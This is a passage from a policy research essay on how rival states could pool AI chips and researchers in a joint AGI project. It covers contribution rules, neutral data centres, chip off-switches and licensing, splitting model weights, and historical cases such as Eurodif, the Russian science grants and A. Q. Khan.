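Buying the chips is the simplest option legally. At an assumed price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent, the 6 million that A gives under the proportional rule would cost $120 billion, not including buildings or electricity. Companies might ask for much more, because those chips serve paying customers and the owners could not quickly replace so many. Requisition might cost less up front, but the government would face lawsuits and claims for compensation, and the customers would lose their service. A government with more control over its companies could requisition chips more easily, which is another thing the two sides could argue about.

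Companies would prefer an arrangement that let them keep their chips. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sketches one as an early step towards a single international AI project. Companies would form a joint venture to build highly secure data centres. They would share power and guards provided by the government, while each kept its own dedicated chips. This could improve security and cut costs, but it would do little to reassure a foreign rival, because every company could still train whatever it liked.

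The remaining option is redirecting, in which companies keep the chips they have and the pool takes new ones as they leave the factory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note presented as closer to work in progress, comes nearest to proposing this. It suggests that a joint project could give its members priority access to cutting-edge chips, and perhaps that manufacturers could sell sufficiently advanced chips only to members. Belfield likewise treats access to advanced chips as a main incentive for governments and companies to join.

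### How fast new chips would fill the pool

A one-off transfer would not matter for long, whatever its size. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If A gave away 6 million H100-equivalents and then kept buying at the pace this growth implies, it would replace them all in about six months.

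The same growth works in the pool's favour if the pool gets the new chips. Call the compute sold in the last nine months before the agreement 1 unit. The nine months before that brought ½ a unit, the nine months before those ¼, and so on, and the whole series adds up to 2. The first nine months after the agreement also bring 2 units, as much as the world had ever bought before. In general, if growth stays steady and nobody retires old chips, the share of all compute sold since the start is

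1 − 2^(−t/9)

where t is the number of months that have passed. It comes to half after nine months and three quarters after eighteen.

The result does not depend much on chip sales continuing to grow. If sales stayed flat from the day of the agreement, new chips would still make up half of all compute after about 13 months. Since old chips wear out or become too expensive to run, the real share of new ones would be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

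If A and B sent every new chip to the pool, after a year it would contain about 20 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of their combined compute. That matches the share under the 60% rule, but neither government would have taken chips from a company's data centre. New chips would also be easier for inspectors to track than old ones.

But with this route, A and B would keep all the chips they started with, even as the pool outgrew their national programmes. After that first year A would still have 10 million at home, compared with 4 million under the proportional rule, so its rival would have as many old chips to inspect as on the first day. To reduce that number, states would have to hand over some existing chips too, or wait for them to wear out.

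Companies would also fight hard against losing every new chip, since that would stop their growth. If the pool took only half of the new chips, A's own stock would still rise from 10 million to about 17.6 million in a year. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar gap because it lists buying frontier chips as a benefit of membership, so members could keep building up their own stocks. A pool that included China would also need a claim on the output of Chinese factories, because a queue at TSMC doesn't affect the chips China makes.

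### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's note sets out membership and shares in unusual detail, using as its model Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a global communications satellite network. The new body would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

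The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that agreed not to train frontier models. Half of that 10% would be split equally among those countries and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and members could contribute money, goods or services.

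Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other founders would have another 15%, giving the founders 67% in total, just over the two-thirds threshold.

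These checks on American power are weaker than they look. The draft treaty at the end of the note requires the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' agreement. It also does not settle what happens to the votes on shares that companies buy. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 68%, and could pass major decisions alone.

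The founders' condition would matter even more in a pool of two states. Two thirds of two founders means both, so B could veto major decisions however few chips it gave. A might find this hard to accept, but without the veto B would have little reason to trust a project in which A held 77% of the votes.

Forethought's proposal would also forbid members from doing training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project, unless the project approved the run and could check that the resulting AI would not be able to do much AI research by itself. Pooling alone could not enforce this limit, because a member could exceed it with chips it kept or hid. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. At this rate, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that B keeps in the example would reach the limit in 24 days, and a hidden stock of 500,000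 would reach it in about two months.

So this design depends on good verification more than it helps provide it. The ban is meant to give the project a monopoly, which would let it slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. The shared data centres, with off-switches that every founding state's leaders could use, are meant mainly to stop the United States from taking over. China could join later, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would refuse.

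Belfield goes further and calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has too many military uses and the risk of spying is too high. He proposes instead a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. He thinks a project run by several governments could signal peaceful intentions to rivals better than a purely American one. This is the closest he comes to the verification argument, but China would have no chips or staff in the project, so it would have to take much of the reassurance on trust.

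### Pools for everyone else

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", their term for countries that have fallen behind the United States and China in AI, pool compute, talent and data to train frontier models together. Their plan was published in November 2025 and led from the same Oxford institute as the study by Harack and colleagues. Its stated aims are sovereignty, democratic values, competitiveness, innovation and national security, and do not include making anyone's AI easier to verify.

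The group would start with much less compute than the United States or China. Abecassis and colleagues put the compute of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, against 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. These totals are far too low, apparently because they come from a database of AI supercomputers that covers only a fraction of world capacity. ChinaTalk estimates that China alone has 2.8 million. The ratios may still be roughly right. If so, the United States has nearly fourteen times as much compute as the rest of the G7 combined.

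The plan depends on European projects to narrow the gap. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, already has 24,000 AI processors, and Abecassis and colleagues expected five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. In July 2026 the European Union raised the number to as many as seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. The US government could therefore limit the size of the pool without being a member.

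Abecassis and colleagues answer that clever research can make up for a shortage of chips. Their examples are DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. This is encouraging for the partnership, but it also makes verification harder, because a hidden project with good researchers could do the same.

Seven European countries have since started their own pool, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. The laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle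 : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding totals more than €1 billion and that the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI, and its members are allies with little reason to fear each other's hidden chips. Their contributions would not reassure a rival either, because each government is offering time on supercomputers that it keeps and could withdraw that time whenever it liked. Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg, says the members have yet to settle exactly how much each will contribute.

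The amount of computing time is also small. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weak source, puts it at 100 million processor-hours a year. About 11,400 processors running nonstop, or less than half of Jupiter, would provide that much. If each is about as powerful as an H100, EFAI would need roughly seven years to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ calculations.

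Private companies spend far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned as much as $740 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on AI. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of €1 billion about every fourteen hours and match the €30 billion planned for all the gigafactories in under three weeks.

The amount a pool would need to keep up is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster of chips costing $20.6 billion. At the same rate of growth, a run would cost about $37 billion in 2030. Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade, more than the four companies planned to spend in total in 2026. States that committed fixed sums of money could find within a few years that they had promised far too little.

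## Placing the pooled computers so that no state can take them back

Pooled chips are hard for a state to take back mainly when they are in another country, which the state would have to invade to reach them. How much a state loses by leaving the project therefore depends on who hosts the chips.

In the illustrative example, the two states pool chips under the proportional rule. State A gives 6.0 million H100-equivalents and keeps 4.0 million, while State B gives 1.8 million and keeps 1.2 million, so the pool holds 7.8 million. Suppose A later leaves and seizes every pooled chip on its territory, while B and the project continue with the rest. The table shows what each side would have, in millions of H100-equivalents.

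| Where the pooled chips are | A leaves with | Change from A's original 10.0 | B and the project have |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in neutral states | 4.0 | −6.0 | 9.0 |
| Each state hosts what it gave | 10.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Half in A, half in neutral states | 7.9 | −2.1 | 5.1 |
| All in A | 11.8 | +1.8 | 1.2 |

If each state hosts its own contribution, A can leave with everything it contributed and will have lost nothing by pooling. If A hosts the whole pool, it can also take B's chips, which increases its lead over B from 3.3:1 to almost 10:1.

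A state loses chips by leaving only if it gave the pool more than it hosts. The members' net losses from leaving add up to the number of chips on neutral soil. So if A and B host the whole pool between them, one would gain by leaving exactly what the other would lose. Even if each hosted half, A would lose 2.1 million chips by leaving, while B, which gave only 1.8 million and would host 3.9 million, would gain 2.1 million.

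Forethought's proposed project would put half its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States supplied chips in line with its 52% stake, it could seize the machines on its soil and end up with only 2% of the pool less than it contributed. The location of the machines would therefore give the United States almost no reason to keep to the deal, so Forethought has to rely on other safeguards.

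### Neutral data centres

The table's first row requires data centres that neither A nor B controls alone. Harack and colleagues propose that a third country or an international body run them, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would guard the entrances, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Inspectors would check the building against its plans and confirm which machines it held and how they were connected. Afterwards, cameras and other sensors would watch for tampering without revealing what the chips were computing, and inspectors would return for repairs and random checks.

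Repairs alone would give inspectors a lot of work, because each replacement chip would be an opportunity to bring in an altered part. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites figures from one computing cluster where staff replaced 0.36% of one type of AI chip a year and 0.82% of another. The sample was small, but at those rates a pool of 7.8 million chips would need roughly 75 to 175 replacements a day.

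Harack and colleagues mainly want neutral data centres for checking compliance, but they see four advantages in using large ones to develop and run AI as well. Inspectors could check a model in the building where it was trained, so nobody would have to send sensitive files elsewhere. A rival would trust the site more than one run by the state under inspection. A few large sites would be cheaper to monitor than many small ones. Finally, a state that put chips there would lose them if it left, which would make its promise to stay more believable.

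A host would also be more tempted to seize a large site. Harack and colleagues see no reason to think a neutral data centre used only for verification would give its host much power. In the example, however, a host that seized the whole pool would have nearly twice as many chips as A kept at home. States could divide the pool among several hosts, as Harack and colleagues suggest for verification centres, but they would then have more sites to guard.

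The states might have to divide the pool anyway because it would need so much electricity. It would draw between 6 and 11 gigawatts, depending on how efficient its chips were, while Switzerland uses about 6.5 gigawatts on average.

Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they admit some security problems have no publicly known solution. No civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hackers, and fixing this would take years. Joint monitoring makes the data centre harder to secure, because the data inspectors rely on has to leave the building, which gives attackers another way in.

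The chips themselves may be untrustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that any company in the supply chain could have built in a secret weakness. China, for example, would have reason to distrust a neutral data centre full of American-designed chips. Processors with openly published designs are easier to check but much slower. Building hardware that both sides trusted might take years of joint work, although Scher and Thiergart think several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with suspect chips.

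Hackers or a chip supplier could defeat a neutral data centre without anyone noticing. The host's army could also do it, but everyone would know within hours.

In case that happened, each side might keep the right to wipe the machines' memory, or to destroy the machines, without asking the other. Wiping would protect secrets but leave the host with working chips. Destroying the chips would deny them to the host, but a right to do so would also make it easier for members to leave. If A left and the project carried on, A would have 4.0 million chips against 9.0 million. If A destroyed the pool as it left, it would have 4.0 million against B's 1.2 million, the same 3.3 to 1 lead as before the agreement. States should therefore be more willing to grant each other a right to wipe data than a right to destroy chips.

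### Chips that stop without permission

Another way to protect the pool is to make its chips useless to anyone who seizes them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip containing thousands of tiny security circuits, each controlling some operation the chip needs. Each circuit has a computing allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on. To get more, the circuit generates a random number, and whoever controls the switch sends back a licence signed for that number. The circuit checks the signature, adds to its allowance and then subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit and the part of the chip it controls stop working.

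*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password for a set amount of computing. A thief cannot reuse an old licence, because each one works only for a single random number. Disconnecting the chip from the internet does not help either, because the chip stops unless new licences arrive.

Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working parts beside them, and repeat this on each additional chip. If A hosted the whole pool and seized it, A would need to unlock 77% of the chips just to get back the 6.0 million it had given.

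Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars. A host state that had openly seized the chips would be a much harder opponent. The state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, or it might know a secret weakness in the encryption. Other states would notice the seizure, but they might not know how many chips the host had unlocked.

They might also miss a weakness planted in advance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices in detail. This would have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a rigged batch of 1,000. Sampling would be less useful against a flaw in the shared design, because every device would match the plans. For that problem, they suggest fitting two security processors, one made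 by each bloc, and locking the device whenever the two disagree.

None of this hardware is ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) classes off-switches as plausible but notes that they lack a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that locks of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. They could spread faster if every new chip had a lock, because at today's growth rates new chips would make up three quarters of all compute within 18 months.

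Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a stopgap that would add licences to existing chips through their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. It could be ready within a year for chips with the right security features, which public documents suggest the H100 has. But a state with the chips in its possession would have a better chance of breaking this version, because an attacker would have to defeat fewer points in it.

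### Who signs the licences

States can share control of the chips by deciding how many members must sign each licence. If every member must sign, any member can switch off the whole pool by refusing. If one signature is enough, a member that has seized chips can license them itself.

Two states, A and B, could give a third key to a neutral country and require any two signatures to run the pooled chips. A would then need the neutral country's help to run chips it had seized, and B could not switch off the pool alone. But B and the neutral country could together shut A out. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand a veto for this sort of reason, which would again create the danger that one of them will switch everything off. Ansari classes this kind of joint control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

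Someone could also destroy or steal the keys. Harack and colleagues note that if five states hold keys and all five must sign, an enemy can stop all future licences by destroying one key. Backup copies reduce this risk but make the keys easier to steal. If A stole enough keys, it could hide the theft until it seized the chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock all of them.

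Forethought's off-switches, which the leaders of all nine founding countries could use, carry a similar risk. If any one leader could act alone, a single hacked or hostile government could halt the project. Forethought's draft treaty specifies where the machines should go but does not mention the off-switches.

Joint licences can also put the honest side at a disadvantage. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state might secretly find a way around the locks on a very large number of chips. It could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rivals' chips locked while its own ran freely. They think agreements that only verify what states do may be more stable, because a state that catches its rival cheating can respond immediately. A pool could reduce this danger by locking only the pooled chips. B would still have 1.2 million chips it could use without anyone's permission, but A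 would also want to inspect them.

### Splitting the model weights

Off-switches protect the chips but not the models, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Forethought would therefore encrypt the model weights, if this proves technically feasible, and give each founding country a part. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Cryptographers know how to split a key into nine pieces so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, but six of the other eight founders could unlock them without it.

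Encryption protects stored copies well but is less effective for a model in use, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. A host with access to the machines, or an employee bribed by another state, could try to copy the weights then. Some chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but Harack and colleagues warn that very detailed measurements of a chip's power use can still reveal information. The other members might never find out about a theft, because the original would remain in place.

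Splitting the weights also would not stop a state that seized enough working chips from training its own model. With the 11.8 million H100-equivalents in the table's last row, A could reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ calculations in about two and a half days.

### When a host uses force

A neutral host could seize the chips even if it had promised to treat the site like a foreign embassy, and a stronger country could invade the host and take them. States can make seizure less rewarding by spreading the pool across several countries, an idea that also appeared in a 1946 American plan for international ownership of nuclear plants. If four neutral countries each hosted a quarter of the example's pool, each could seize at most 1.95 million chips from its own territory.

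Off-switches would delay a state that seized the chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so seized chips would soon stop working and the state would have to break the locks to use them again. If that took 18 months, then at recent growth rates the chips' share of the world's total would fall to a quarter of what it was on the day of the seizure. The other members could use those 18 months to build more chips, impose sanctions or threaten war.

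### How fast chips lose their value

The same growth makes it easier for members to leave. On the day A joins, its 6.0 million pooled chips are 60% of all the chips it owns. Suppose the pool receives no new chips while A keeps buying, so that A's total doubles every nine months. If A left after one year, it would lose only about a quarter of its chips, and after two years less than a tenth.

The old chips would still work. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud service retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. Cloud companies usually spread the cost of AI chips over about six years in their accounts, though sceptics think three would be more realistic.

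Old chips can also earn money. The H100 came out in 2022, but an index of transactions put its rent at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a chip rented out all year would bring in about $24,000, more than the $20,000 purchase price assumed earlier, although the owner would also have to pay for electricity and the building. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has signed contracts into 2029 for Nvidia chips that came out in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

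Part of the reason is a shortage of electricity and data centres, which keeps older sites in demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that older chips can run freely available models cheaply. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has an interest in this market, but its argument fits the rental figures. But if electricity stays scarce long enough, owners may want to replace old chips sooner, because newer ones do more computing per watt.

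For now, a state that abandoned its pooled chips would lose something that stays valuable for years. But the loss would matter less and less in a race against a rival as both sides acquired many newer chips. For leaving to remain a large loss, the pool has to keep receiving new chips under whatever contribution rule the members choose.

State A could leave the project quietly by stopping its chip deliveries and blaming factory delays, rather than by storming a data centre. If inspectors were tracking chips from the factory, State B would notice. Without this tracking, A might have a large lead by the time B was sure what was happening.

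### Iran's stake in a French uranium plant

The harder it is to take chips out of a pool, the more each contributor has to trust whoever runs it. Iran's experience with Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations, shows what can go wrong. Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain set it up in 1973. The plant was in France and operated under French law, and the other partners had no access to the technology. This reduced the risk that a partner would use it to make nuclear weapons, but also left the others dependent on France.

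Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that in 1974 the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the revolution in 1979, the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The plant began operating that year but never delivered any fuel to Iran.

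The two countries then spent more than a decade arguing about the money. French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled contracts and tried to freeze the loan repayments that France owed Iran. One dispute led to a 1982 French court case, *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*. According to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987), France agreed to repay $330 million of the loan as part of a deal to send the dispute to arbitration, which Iran's parliament approved in May 1987.

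Iran and France seemed close to a final settlement in July 1991, but French newspapers reported that Iran's foreign minister had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. The request stopped the signing (*Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, Los Angeles Times). The two sides settled at the end of that year, and Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran still wanted uranium under the old contract, but France said the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any.

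Iran kept its shares throughout. It owned 40% of Sofidif, a company that owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was 10%. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that this stake gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to any uranium. Iran could not collect its dividends either, because France had blocked them under UN sanctions.

Iran had cancelled first and eventually got its loan back with interest, so France did not simply cheat its partner. But when Iran changed its mind, its shares did not help it get uranium from a plant that another country controlled. A state that pooled chips could end up in the same position if it left for a few years and then wanted to return, or if it quarrelled with the country hosting them.

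A treaty could reduce this risk by setting out what a departing member gets back and whether it can rejoin. It could also take the project out of the host's sole legal control. Urenco, another European enrichment company, operates under an agreement between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Members could insist on receiving their share of computing time every month instead of waiting for a finished model, so they would have less to lose in a dispute.

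Iran, however, has used the Eurodif affair to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and should enrich uranium at home.

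## Pooling researchers and limiting what knowledge flows home

Pooling researchers slows a national programme only while they stay away, and they can leave the joint project. Unlike pooling chips, it also carries the risk that they return knowing much more than when they left.

While they are away, the effect could be large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress in AI is proportional to

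L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments. Suppose State A has 1,000 good AI researchers, an invented figure, and sends 600 of them to the joint project. If its compute at home stays the same, its pace falls to 0.4^0.55, or about 60% of what it was. If A pooled 60% of its research compute instead and kept its staff, its pace would fall to about 66%. By this measure people matter slightly more than chips, at least while people do all the research. The exponents are only one modeller's choice, though, and the model treats all researchers as equally good.

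### Checking where the researchers are

The simplest control is a list of the people each state is sending, which the project uses to confirm that they arrive and keep attending. Exclusive contracts would bar them from working for anyone else while they work on the project. The project could require them to live on site and could limit their travel and outside contacts, as the Manhattan Project did. It could also let them use only approved devices. Harack and colleagues discuss measures like these mostly as controls that a state might impose on its own staff and then have to prove to its rivals.

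A joint project makes some of that easier to prove. If one of A's researchers works in her home country, A would find it very hard to show that she never helps with a secret project in the evenings. If she lives at a neutral site and shares an office with B's researchers, B can see for itself where she spends her time.

But B also needs to know whether A left good people off the list. Gaps in publications can offer a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so B could infer less today from a name missing from publications.

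Harack and colleagues think states would find personnel controls extremely difficult to verify. A government can fully disclose how it manages its scientists and still secretly use loyalty tests or threats. AI systems might one day monitor every key researcher, but spies would badly want access to such a system, and it would miss anyone the state had not declared. They think it is easier to account for all the most advanced chips than for everyone who might know a particular fact.

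They are also sceptical about interviews. An agreement could oblige staff to tell the truth, but the state under inspection usually decides who knows what and can give the sensitive work to people it trusts. In a joint project, B could most easily question the researchers living at the site, but they would be among the least likely to know about a secret project, because A would keep anyone who knew about it at home.

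A more elaborate scheme would send each member of a designated group to a neutral building at regular intervals to report any violations in private, perhaps with an offer to resettle them and their families abroad. To protect other secrets, each person might answer only yes or no, and the building's operators would combine the answers before releasing them. Harack and colleagues think the state could still get around this by hiding violations from everyone in the group or threatening members' relatives. They expect whistleblower schemes to help in open settings such as academic research in free societies, but not with armies or secret government projects.

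Limits on later jobs have a different weakness. The project might bar researchers from joining a national programme for two years after leaving, but their own governments would have to enforce the ban, and those governments would gain most from breaking it. The project could instead hold back part of each researcher's pay until the two years were over, but a determined government could easily replace the lost pay.

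### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Russia in the 1990s provides the best evidence on whether outsiders can keep experts away from dangerous work. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that impoverished weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States set up the International Science and Technology Center, which began operating in 1994. It paid for civilian research by teams that had to include some weapons researchers. By December 2007 it had funded 2,578 proposals with $785 million (Gerber and Ball, 2008, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*).

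The US State Department sponsored a survey to find out whether the money was working. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers asked 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at Russian institutes whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005, *International Security*) reports that about a fifth said they would consider it.

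The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 12% of scientists with Western grants would consider going, compared with 25% of those without. Ball concluded that "the programs work". Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, which suggests that income alone does not explain the gap.

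The grants may not account for the whole 25% figure, because they weren't awarded at random. Scientists who won them may already have had better careers and more friends in the West. Comparing the winners only with applicants who lost would be a fairer test, but the 25% figure combines those applicants with a group three times as large that had never applied.

The survey also missed the people who worried governments most. The article's abstract describes the respondents as weapons scientists, but the sample came from open institutes that did both civilian and military research. Russia's atomic ministry refused access to its institutes. In 2004 the researchers got into 11 closed biological institutes, on condition that the institutes' own employees carried out the interviews. Gerber and Ball left those answers out of their later analysis, partly because the scientists probably knew their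 interviewers. A state that asked to interview its rival's AI researchers might also be told that the rival's employees must carry out the interviews.

Most importantly, the scientists only said what they would consider doing. The interviewers told them that the study would evaluate Western aid, so some may have exaggerated the danger to keep receiving grants, while others may have hidden their real plans. A job in one of the four countries also might not have involved weapons. What scientists actually did looks more reassuring. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, found that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to try to make a living as traders and handymen in Russian cities.

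However, the US National Academies warned that even one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage. Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite the project's controls. Experts can also spread what they know without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed one such course, for Iranian students in St Petersburg, on grounds of national security.

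The Center's approach would be much harder to repeat with AI, because the project would be bidding against rich companies and governments for researchers. The Center spent about $11,300 on each of its 69,218 participants over more than a decade. That helped a Russian physicist whose salary had collapsed, but a researcher at a leading AI company can earn as much in a couple of weeks.

The Center also left scientists in the institutes where they already worked. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) argued that it had probably undone any good it did by supporting what were still weapons institutes. A defender in the same report credited it with creating a Russian civilian research community almost from scratch. A joint AI project would avoid the problem the critic raised by moving researchers out of their home institutes, but like the Center, it would depend on their governments' consent.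 Less than twenty years after the Center's founding, Russia began signalling that it would withdraw, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Even a joint project that kept all its staff could make its members more dangerous. Unlike a chip, which can be in only one place, knowledge can be copied, so the project may teach all its members what they need to continue developing AI alone.

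Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with an engineering firm in Amsterdam. The firm did work for Urenco, a European company developing centrifuges that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered to help. That autumn he spent 16 days at the Dutch enrichment site in Almelo, translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and details of the parts suppliers, and never returned to the job.

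Urenco lost no centrifuges. Pakistan built its own from the designs, could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Pakistan was not a member of Urenco, and Khan worked only for a subcontractor. In a joint AI project, rival governments would choose the staff themselves and could ask them what they had learned. Staff might feel that refusing to answer was closer to treason than answering.

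Pakistan took roughly a decade to turn drawings into bomb material because it had to buy or make thousands of precise parts. A state that brought home AI methods would similarly need compute, so the pool can still limit what it does with them. But if the state already has suitable chips, it can try a new training method the same week, without a delay like the years spent machining rotors.

Knowledge can also leak legally and in the open. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the laboratory among the foreign ventures that helped China's technology industry grow. Other countries benefited too, because a team at the laboratory introduced a neural network design in 2015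 that researchers everywhere adopted. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a leading state may refuse to cooperate if it expects its rival to gain more than it does.

### What members could take home

Training methods are the easiest knowledge for researchers to take home, because they can remember the main ideas. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

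In the illustrative example, State B pools 60% of its chips and keeps 1.2 million H100-equivalents at home. Methods that cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 would make those chips as useful as B's original 3 million. If the project's methods improved at the rate Epoch AI estimated and B's researchers took everything they learned home, that would take about 11 months. The 450,000 chips that B might be hiding would also become 2.5 times as useful.

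B would have discovered some of these methods without the project, so only part of its gain comes from the pool. A small programme might also gain less than the calculation suggests. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that much of the progress in methods depends on working at large scale, which a state with few chips could not do.

But progress may also have sped up since 2023. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the American AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the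 benchmarks. If twice the pace meant that better methods halved the compute needed every four months instead of eight, B would need only about five months to make up for the chips it had pooled.

Model weights are harder to memorise but more valuable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable hard drive. The project could split the stored weights among its members, but researchers who study or modify a model usually need the complete set.

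A member could also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. It could use distillation, which means asking the model a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models. A government could collect that many answers if 10,000 officials each asked the project's model 80 questions. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, but it would cost far less to make, and the questions could look like ordinary work.

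### Ways to limit the leaks, and what they cost

The project could divide its research into compartments, so that each person learned only one part. If every compartment contained people from both A and B, each government could reassemble the whole by questioning one of its own researchers from each compartment. The project could prevent this by putting A's researchers in some compartments and B's in others, but then neither state could check the other's work. Bucknall and colleagues warn that rivals could use cooperation to plant hidden weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Separate compartments would make this easier. Dividing the research would also slow it down, and fewer researchers would understand the system well enough to notice if it was dangerous.

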